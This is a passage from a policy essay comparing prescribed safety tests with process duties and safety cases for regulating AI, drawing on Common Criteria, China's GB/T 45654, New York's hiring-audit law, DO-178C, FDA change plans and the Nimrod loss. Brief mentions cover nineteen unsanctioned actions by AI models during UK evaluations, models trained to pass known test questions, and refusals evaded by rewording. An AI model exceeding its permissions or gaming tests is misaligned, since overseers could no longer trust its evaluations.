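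Software security has already moved from general assessments towards set tests. Thirty-one nations use Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, according to the National Information Assurance Partnership, which oversees the American scheme (NIAP, 2023). Military and other government buyers rely on the results.

Products used to receive an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines this as a point on a predefined scale of assurance requirements. To reach a higher level, a vendor had to give the evaluators more evidence, much of it in documents such as design descriptions and records of its own tests. The level therefore showed how thoroughly the evaluators had examined the product, but not which security features they had checked, since each vendor chose which features to claim.

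Two firewalls at the same level could have been evaluated on quite different claims. Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a hardware vendor's guide, describes products as very difficult to compare under this system. In 2013 NIAP stopped accepting evaluations based on the levels and moved to protection profiles, which set the same security requirements for every product of a given type. Corsec's *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* attributes the change partly to the cost and slowness of evaluations at the higher levels. NIAP hoped that cheaper and faster evaluations would persuade more vendors to take part, giving government buyers more choice. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation*, another vendor's guide, gives the aim of the newer profiles as "achievable, repeatable, testable" results, which is close to what the court wanted from the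 crash dummy.

Set tests were possible because each profile covered a narrow type of product. An assurance level had to suit firewalls, databases and smart cards alike. These products have few functions in common, but every vendor can produce a design document, so the assurance scale came to rely on paperwork. A profile for network equipment, by contrast, can require a device to lock an account after a certain number of wrong passwords. The tester enters that many wrong passwords, then the right one, and checks that the device refuses it.

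A general-purpose model is closer to the firewall, database and smart card combined. Nobody can list everything it is supposed to do, let alone everything it should be unable to do. But some safeguards are narrower. A filter meant to block requests for help with a few dangerous pathogens has one job, and experts could plausibly agree on how to test it. Prescribed tests might therefore work for particular safeguards well before anybody could write one for a whole model.

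The profiles also need constant upkeep. NIAP relies on technical communities of government agencies, vendors, academics and testing laboratories to write the requirements and keep them current. atsec (2013), a security evaluation company, complained that the new profiles set many objectives for what a product should do but none for assurance, meaning how much confidence a buyer should have after the evaluation. A device can pass every listed test and still have a flaw that none of them checks for. The old levels at least made evaluators look at how the vendor had designed the product.

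### China's 90 per cent

GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025, is the nearest thing to a prescribed safety test for generative AI. It covers text, images, audio and video from services offered to the public. It lists 31 types of risk, including inciting subversion of state power, gender discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and harm to someone's health. A service passes the main test if at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers contain none of these risks.

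| Check | Bank or data set | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks, on both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
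| Training data | All data of each type, such as text or images | 4,000 items checked by people, and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable to people, and 98% to software |

The two refusal tests are cleverly drafted. A model could score well on safety by declining to answer anything remotely sensitive, so the State Administration for Market Regulation included questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health. The 90 per cent figure also applies to the model's own output before any other processing, so filtering the answers afterwards should not improve the score.

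These numbers have less legal force than they appear to. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists the document as a recommended national standard. Of the figures in the table, only the 90 per cent pass mark appears in the standard's main text, and the rest are in an appendix headed "for Reference". The binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, written about an earlier draft of the standard, describes the requirements as a supporting document for the measures. The measures require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

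The standard exists partly to support this filing process. It is formally optional, and a provider could probably use a different method, but the provider would then have to satisfy officials working from a ready-made list of numbers. Most providers therefore have good reason to follow the standard. But in a note to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because competition is so fierce and Chinese companies update their models so quickly.

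A more basic weakness is that the standard contains no questions. It sets the size of the question bank and the number of questions for each type of risk, and requires a monthly update, but it does not specify who writes the questions or how hard they should be. A provider assessing its own service would presumably write or buy them. One provider might ask outright for a racist joke, which almost any modern model will decline to write, while another puts the same request inside a long piece of fiction. If both models score 93 per cent, the second is very likely safer, but the scores would not show this.

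The question bank has the same fault as the dummy's neck, since two testers can follow GB/T 45654 exactly and get different results for the same model. But publishing a set of questions for all testers to use would let developers train their models on the answers, much as some carmakers built engines that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. A regulator could avoid both problems by keeping one secret bank and using it on every model, but it would have to write new questions constantly and keep them from leaking.

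The single pass mark also doesn't show how a model does on each type of risk. For 14 of the 31 types, including harm to a person's physical or mental health, the bank needs only 20 questions per type. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of those 20. A model that gave harmful answers to all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably.

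The standard includes little measurement of what a model could do for a determined attacker. The scored tests cover only what the model answers and what it refuses, so a model able to guide a novice to a biological weapon could pass them as long as it refused the questions in the bank. The sampling method doesn't require testers to fine-tune the model or find out its full ability. Despite the standard's many numbers, a large share of the assessment is a review of documents. Assessors check whether the provider has training records for the people who label its data, a complaints procedure and a strategy for managing updates.

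### New York's impact ratio

In the United States, New York City prescribes a fixed calculation for testing some AI hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must hire an independent auditor each year to check the tool for bias. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* sets out what the auditor has to calculate.

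For a tool that picks candidates to go forward, the auditor divides the number selected in each race and sex category by the number who applied. This gives the selection rate. The impact ratio is

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category.

If 200 men apply and 60 advance, their selection rate is 0.30. If 150 women apply and 39 advance, theirs is 0.26. The impact ratio for women is 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.87. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scored above the median instead of the selection rate.

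Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing the figure and can keep using the tool, although the employer might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. New York's law sets a procedure but no passing score, so it is only part of a prescribed test.

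Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first sixteen months, 116 in all. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, and 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the formula puts the most selected category in the denominator.

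The data caused more trouble than the arithmetic. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results. In the example above, suppose that another 50 applicants had not stated their sex and that all of them were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 39 ÷ 200, or 0.195, and the ratio would be 0.65. If all 50 advanced, the rate would be 89 ÷ 200, or 0.445, and the ratio would be about 1.48. With a published ratio of 0.87, women could therefore be at a clear disadvantage or a large advantage.

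The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases. When they calculated such ranges for the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the rest.

Employers could also pool data with other users of the same tool, so an audit might contain little or nothing about the employer that published it. The rule allowed test data when there was not enough real data, and one auditor had used scores from a random number generator. The use of the median is another weakness, because a company that interviews only the top 5 per cent of candidates learns little from a ratio based on the top half. Women might be well represented in the top half even if hardly any reach the interview.

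*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The investigators could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the tool's score and a manager's opinion equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, even if the score eliminates half of the applicants.

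Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential ones. The department depended on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

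Supporters of prescribed tests can fairly say that New York did not try their idea. The law's scope let employers exclude themselves, no audit result had a consequence, and the department barely checked compliance. Some of this came to light partly because the law specified what an audit had to contain. Outsiders could see that a ratio above 1 was wrong, and the Comptroller's staff could recheck the department's work. They would have had much less to check under a law that asked employers to take reasonable steps against bias.

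But the test had faults of its own. If the city rewrote the definition and every employer complied, it would receive thousands of audits with missing data, pooled results and a median cut-off that few employers use to make decisions. A pass mark of 0.8 would not fix these problems, and it would give employers a reason to choose whichever data set let them pass. To prevent that, the city would have to specify whose data the auditor uses, how to treat applicants who do not state their race or sex, and which cut-off matches the employer's actual practice. Measuring one ratio for one kind of tool would require all these rules, and the people who would have to write Protocol B do not yet agree on what to measure.

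## The case for prescribing how testing is done

Supporters of process duties accept that nobody can yet write Protocol B, but they argue that the law can still make developers plan their tests, run them to a demanding standard and act on the results. Aviation regulators, for example, have never issued a list of tests for flight software, but they have firm rules about when a manufacturer has tested it enough.

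### When to regulate the planning

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulations by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. In a sausage factory, a technology rule governs production, for instance by requiring a certain kind of oven. A performance rule governs the product, such as by limiting the bacteria in the finished sausages. Management-based regulation governs planning by requiring the factory to work out where contamination could occur and what to do about it.

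A regulator can choose the right oven for every factory only if the factories work in much the same way and change little from year to year. It can limit the bacteria only if it has an affordable way to measure them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for regulating firms' planning is strongest when neither condition holds, because that is when firms have the greatest knowledge advantage over the regulator.

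Frontier AI fits this description. Its few developers build broadly similar models, but Coglianese and Lazer also count an industry as varied if its technology changes quickly, and AI changes very quickly. Its output is also hard to measure, because inspectors cannot sample catastrophes that have not happened as they would sample sausages. Model evaluations are only a rough substitute.

American meat regulation shows how much a process duty can demand. Government inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to chart every stage of production, find the points where they could control a hazard, and set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. If a batch misses the limit, the plant must find and remove the cause and keep unsafe meat off the market. The plant chooses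 its own limits and needs no approval in advance, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, take samples, and find a violation if the plan is inadequate or the plant ships contaminated food.

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires much less. Firms that use large quantities must analyse their use, write a plan to reduce it and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. They do not have to follow the plan, and the public cannot see it. A firm can therefore meet the planning duty with complete documents even if its use of chemicals does not fall, whereas the meat plant breaks the law if it ships contaminated food, however good its records are. Both laws impose process duties, and a law on frontier models could resemble either one.

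Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may know best how to reduce a risk but do not always want to pay for it. A duty to search for hazards helps a little, since a firm may find some that are in its own interest to fix. Where safety costs more than it saves, their theory depends on the regulator making sure that firms build the public goal into their plans and carry them out.

### Leashes and guardrails

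*Leashes, not guardrails*, by Coglianese and Crum, applies this theory to AI. A guardrail is a fixed barrier that suits a road with a known course. Coglianese and Crum think AI has too many forms and uses, and changes too often, for regulators to map its course. They want the law to put AI on a leash instead, which allows some movement but needs a person to hold it.

The law would require a firm to run a management system for its AI. The firm would document what the AI is for, identify how it could fail, write procedures to reduce the risks and keep checking whether the procedures work. The law could also require particular practices, such as adversarial testing during training, and open the firm's records to regulators or outside auditors.

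Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona one night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian or predict whether their paths would cross. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. With such a review, legislators would not have had to think of a night-time test in advance.

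AI's variety is a stronger argument against one test for all AI than against a test for one danger. A law on biological weapons does not also have to cover AI that recommends films or screens for cancer. Coglianese and Crum accept that an AI-assisted braking system could face the same test as other brakes. They also think a regulation might require chatbots to respond in a set way when someone asks how to harm themselves, for instance by giving details of a crisis line. They would add such rules to the management system without replacing it.

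Variety alone is therefore a weak objection to Protocol B, and measurement is a bigger obstacle. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese argues that performance standards work only if regulators can clearly specify the desired outcome and monitor it. Even for safety, he writes, one must ask "Exactly how safe is safe enough?"

Coglianese and Crum would make oversight stricter or looser depending on the risk and the firm's record. If a type of model had leaked sensitive information before, its developer might face more frequent monitoring or have to get its plan approved. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after similar rules took effect. But they warn that without audits, firms can "go through the motions" when they write their plans.

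### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues would begin with a principle, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and add detailed rules later. In the meantime, they want intrusive supervision. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would also need the power to correct practices that fell short of the principle.

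Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this proposal: the risks are poorly understood and changing, safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve those practices and rich enough to cope with a vague law. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so someone has to watch them closely, and that regulators know less than developers but can judge a company's practices more easily than they could write detailed rules.

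That last assumption is important. An official might well notice that a developer gave its model one attempt at each task and no tools. Deciding whether a serious attempt at elicitation was good enough is harder, because it takes recent experience with similar models. Schuett and colleagues therefore call for governments to build up expertise urgently, and their proposal would be much weaker without it.

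They would favour more rules if adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could specify them, if people outside the companies could improve those measures about as well as the companies could, and if legal certainty were a key aim. Regulation does not always mature in the order they propose. American nuclear regulators, for example, began with concrete rules written by their own experts and later moved towards principles.

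The American state laws have adopted only the easier half of the proposal. They let developers choose the tests but provide little of the supervision it calls for. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to what Schuett and colleagues wanted, because signatories have to defend their assessments to the AI Office.

### How aviation decides that testing is enough

DO-178C, the main standard for flight software, is the best evidence that a process duty can impose substantive requirements. RTCA, an American standards organisation, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as a way to show that software meets their airworthiness rules, though it is not a law. Manufacturers may propose another way but rarely do.

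Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. They use that assessment to assign the software a level, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to provide.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and every condition within each decision |
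| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something the manufacturer must demonstrate, for example that its tests cover every requirement. For many objectives at the higher levels, DO-178C also requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

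The standard also requires traceability. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into smaller requirements, and link each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can then use these links to find gaps in testing and suspicious code that no requirement calls for.

The manufacturer sets out its approach in a plan and agrees on it with the authority early in the project. In the United States, FAA staff or engineers delegated by the FAA typically review the work at four stages, from planning to final approval. A reviewer can trace a requirement to a test result.

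### Four cases out of eight

At level A, the tests must achieve *modified condition/decision coverage*. They have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to reduce lift. If they rise in flight, the aircraft may crash. In a simplified example, the software raises them if the pilot has armed the system (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Each condition can be true or false, which gives eight cases.

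| Case | A: armed | B: weight on left wheels | C: weight on right wheels | Raise spoilers? | In the chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes | |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes | ✓ |
| 3 | True | False | True | Yes | ✓ |
| 4 | True | False | False | No | ✓ |
| 5 | False | True | True | No | |
| 6 | False | True | False | No | ✓ |
| 7 | False | False | True | No | |
| 8 | False | False | False | No | |

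Level B requires only that the tests produce both outcomes of the decision, and cases 1 and 5 would do that. But suppose the programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote "raise the spoilers if armed". The software would still pass both tests, and the spoilers would rise as soon as the pilot armed them in the air.

Level A requires more. Cases 2 and 6 differ only in A, cases 2 and 4 only in B, and cases 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so these four cases are enough. The programmer's mistake now shows up in case 4, where the pilot has armed the system but the aircraft is still flying.

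The more conditions a decision has, the more cases a well-chosen test set can leave out. A decision with *n* separate conditions has 2ⁿ possible cases, but the set can be as small as *n* + 1. For ten conditions, that means 11 cases instead of 1,024.

Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. If the programmer had written "left wheels or right wheels, but not both", the software would pass all four tests with complete coverage, yet the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing (case 1). To address this, DO-178C requires engineers to derive their tests from the requirements, and any sensible test of a landing requirement would include a landing on both sets of wheels. Engineers then use coverage to check those tests. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code should not be there.

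DO-178C thus sets how thorough the testing must be, while the manufacturer writes every test. A manufacturer that skips case 4 fails to meet an objective, even if it documented the other cases well.

### What coverage would mean for a language model

Test coverage works in aviation because a software tool can count the decisions in a program and report how many of them the tests exercised.

A language model also runs on code, but that code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and almost any prompt, even a question about the weather, covers nearly every statement in it. The model's behaviour depends on the numbers, which training produces. No engineer wrote them to meet a requirement, so nobody can trace a requirement such as "do not help make a biological weapon" to the part of the model that implements it.

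*DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) proposed another measure, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) then found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage uncovered fewer defects and used inputs that were less natural. One unit can contribute to many behaviours, so activating it once gives little evidence about any of them.

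A developer could also list possible situations and report how many it had tested. For the biological weapon, it might list 8 steps that a novice has to complete, 20 languages, 5 sets of tools and 30 known ways of getting around a refusal, which make 24,000 combinations. An outside expert would find the list useful and could point out what was missing. But because the developer wrote the list, it could raise its coverage from 50 to 100 per cent by deleting every combination it had not tested. Testing one combination also reveals little about similar ones, since a model may refuse a question and then answer a slightly reworded version.

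Aviation authorities face the same difficulty when manufacturers want to use neural networks. EASA has published guidance on what it calls learning assurance, which includes checking whether the training and test data cover the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers can check this for a camera that recognises runways, because they can list the relevant altitudes, weather and lighting, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

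Some parts of an AI product suit the aviation method. A developer's software might block an answer if a filter flags it as dangerous biology (A) and the user either is unverified (B) or has broken the rules before (C). This has the same structure as the spoiler decision, so the same four cases would test it. They would show whether the software combines the three signals correctly, but not whether the filter can recognise dangerous biology.

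### Medical devices that keep changing

Makers of medical software face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because many keep updating their products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires them to validate the software, which means confirming with objective evidence that it meets users' needs and suits its intended use. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems. Under these rules, manufacturers design the tests themselves.

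The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) explains what the agency expects, including written requirements, testing in proportion to risk and revalidation after a change. In September 2025 the agency replaced the section on software used in production and quality systems rather than in the devices themselves.

The emphasis on changes came from experience with recalls. The FDA examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those cases, a change made after the software's release had introduced the defect.

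A manufacturer usually needs new authorisation for a significant change to a device, which is awkward for AI that improves with retraining. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking authorisation again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025.

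Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided the new version still finds at least 92 per cent of cases in a reserved test set and does not get noticeably worse for any group of patients. If the new version scores 90 per cent, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company wants the software to detect pneumonia too, it has to go back to the FDA.

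In this arrangement, the company proposes the pass mark and the agency reviews it before anyone knows the result. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to set its threshold in advance, but usually nobody else has to agree to it. SB 53 requires neither a threshold fixed in advance nor outside agreement, because a developer can revise its framework after seeing a result. A regulator could apply the same idea to frontier models by agreeing with a developer which test results would permit an update without a new review. This would be harder because frontier models have many uses, whereas the lung software has one, and the FDA can judge whether 92 per cent is good enough for it.

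### A safety case for the self-driving car

The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems covers a product that can encounter many more situations. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved it in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that it would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

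CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two treaties. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the European Union, Japan and Britain, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

The regulation covers systems that do all the driving. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the authority reviews.

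A manufacturer might claim that its car avoids a child who runs out from between parked vehicles whenever a careful driver would. It would divide this into smaller claims: that the sensors detect the child in time, that the software predicts where the child is going and that the brakes respond quickly enough. Manufacturers have to support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Engineers could vary the child's speed and the light thousands of times in simulation and repeat some of the runs on a track with a dummy, and road trials might reveal situations that nobody had simulated.

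The test environments have to meet credibility criteria. If the simulator predicts that the car will stop in 20 metres and it takes 26 on the track, thousands of simulated successes are weak evidence that the car is safe.

Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product. An audit can examine things a driving test cannot, such as how the company looks for new hazards and who can stop a release. After approval, the car has to record safety data, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* notes that manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences. Regulators can use the reports to check the safety case's claims against what happens on the road.

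The draft rules leave a lot to judgement. A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes them as relying less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement a manufacturer might then seek approval from the more lenient one. Officials are preparing guidance on how to interpret the rules, but it was still under review in September 2026.

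American regulators may also have a problem with safety cases, because an official's view that one is convincing looks a lot like the kind of subjective opinion that the *Chrysler* ruling excluded from federal car safety tests.

### What an AI inspector would have to work with

An inspector at an AI company would struggle to do what an FAA reviewer does, because there would be no complete set of requirements to start from. Developers do publish documents describing how their models should behave, and "do not help anyone make a biological weapon" is a requirement of sorts. But nobody has broken that requirement into parts small enough for engineers to test each one and know that they have finished.

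The inspector would also find different methods at each developer. Aviation engineers and the officials who review their work learn the same techniques, so they can argue about whether a particular test meets an objective. AI evaluators still disagree about the objectives. Until evaluators share a method, an inspector can catch obvious failures, such as a biology test run only on a model that refuses every question, but will struggle to judge how much testing is enough.

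Training inspectors depends partly on money and time. The FAA can rely on experienced engineers inside and outside the agency, many of whom have worked on several certified aircraft. Few people outside the frontier developers have tested a frontier model with full access, and those developers can pay people with that experience far more than a government can.

Incident data may be slowest to arrive. The FDA learned from its recalls that updates caused most of the software failures, and it wrote its guidance accordingly. Article 55 and SB 53 both require developers to report serious incidents, so a record for AI has begun to accumulate. But the worst harms these laws address may happen once or never, so regulators must depend on near misses, which aviation authorities have long recorded along with crashes. The nineteen unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded during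 its evaluations are evidence of this kind, and a few hundred more from different developers would give regulators a much better idea of what to require in a test plan.

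## The case that process duties turn into paperwork

Sceptics expect companies to respond to a vague duty with plans, committees and reports, and officials to accept these as compliance. Scholars call the result *symbolic compliance*, meaning that an organisation adopts procedures that appear to follow a law but barely change the organisation's conduct.

### How procedures come to count as compliance

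In *Working Law* (2016), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman used employment law to explain how process duties turn into paperwork. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work without defining it or setting out how employers should prevent it. Employers turned to lawyers and personnel specialists, who recommended written policies, training sessions and internal complaint procedures. These spread until people expected every responsible employer to have them. When employees sued, judges increasingly accepted the procedures as evidence of fair treatment without asking how well they worked, so the courts were applying a standard that employers had largely written themselves.

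Under two 1998 Supreme Court rulings, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, an employer can defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered. A policy with a complaint procedure is usually the main evidence of that care. An employee who kept quiet because she thought complaining was pointless could therefore lose her case.

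Edelman and her colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such procedures more often over time. In a review of *Working Law*, Hetzler quotes Edelman's description of diversity programmes as "little more than cosmetic compliance".

Outside audits do not necessarily help. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued that auditors cannot watch a hospital treat every patient, so they instead check its system of control, which consists of written procedures, signatures and logs. Hospitals then learn to produce records that are easy to check. The auditor's report may be accurate about the records but reveal little about the treatment. The Illinois auditors' reports could have the same weakness, since the auditors do not have to test a model.

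In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applied Edelman's theory to data protection after interviewing engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products. He argued that people were mistaking training sessions, audits and paper trails for adherence to the law. Facebook is a well-known example, because a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years. The assessor found its controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

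Researchers can sometimes compare a company's paperwork with its conduct. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store after the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The apps' privacy policies did not match where the apps actually sent data. A regulator who read only the policies would have missed this, as would a researcher who relied on companies' own reports.

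Edelman's theory explains how procedures can be empty but does not show that they always are. A complaint procedure that gets harassers dismissed looks much the same on paper as one that nobody uses. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, and answering that requires measuring results.

### The charge against AI frameworks

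Siméon Campos, who founded the French non-profit SaferAI, made a related complaint about frontier AI frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established risk management, he argued, a company first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, then chooses safeguards that keep the risk below that level. Anthropic's framework, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy, described capability levels and safeguards but did not state how much risk would remain if everything went as planned. Campos thought this allowed companies to oversell their policies and underdeliver, while giving policymakers an overly optimistic picture.

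In 2024, Anthropic replaced some precise thresholds with more general descriptions. SaferAI objected that the company was asking the public to trust it where it had previously offered something outsiders could verify.

These complaints concerned voluntary policies, but laws such as California's SB 53 now build on the same documents. The early steps Edelman described are easy to see under SB 53. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" testing, which is vague, and developers have hired specialists to write the descriptions. The law is too new to know whether courts and regulators will accept a tidy framework as proof of care.

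Sceptics also owe something to the disclosure they criticise. Campos could identify what was missing from Anthropic's policy because Anthropic had published it.

### Why offshore operators write safety cases

The worst offshore oil disaster in history led Britain to rely more heavily on a process duty. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killing 167 people.

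Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the day shift had removed a safety valve connected to a pump and had not replaced it by evening. When another pump failed, the night shift started this one, not knowing its valve was missing, and gas escaped. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but workers did not follow it properly or pass on the information at the shift handover. Government inspectors had visited the platform and missed the weaknesses in the permit system.

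Cullen recommended that each operator produce a safety case for its own installation. The operator would identify the major hazards and show how it controlled them, and it could not run the installation until the regulator accepted the case. Britain adopted the requirement in 1992. Cullen wanted operators to think about how their own platforms might kill people, which a list of general rules did not require them to do.

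General rules could also be wrong for a particular platform. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) calls a regulation on firefighting water counter-productive because crews would have done better to concentrate the water where it mattered. He thinks a safety case lets operators tailor such decisions to their own circumstances.

### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Britain extended safety cases to military aircraft in September 2002. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane that already had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

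*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an investigation for the government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. Three design changes, made between about 1969 and 1989, had created the danger. The UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, adds that quite possibly no component failed. A test of whether each part worked as designed could therefore have passed the aircraft. Finding the danger required thinking about how the parts affected one another, which is what a safety case is for.

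BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The UK government manual lists several of the claims about the compartment that turned out to be false.

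| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
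| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft were having about one leak a fortnight |

These errors made the document worse than an incomplete one. If the entry beside "fire in this compartment" had been blank, a reader might have asked what would put the fire out, but the entry listed a suppression system, so readers had no reason to ask.

Crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base could have corrected the entry about the duct immediately, but they took no part in the safety case, and hardly any of them knew it existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

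The review's summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the fire hazard then passed through every check. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", including this one, and deliberately did not tell its customer how much work was unfinished. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

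Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a form to complete. He found that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

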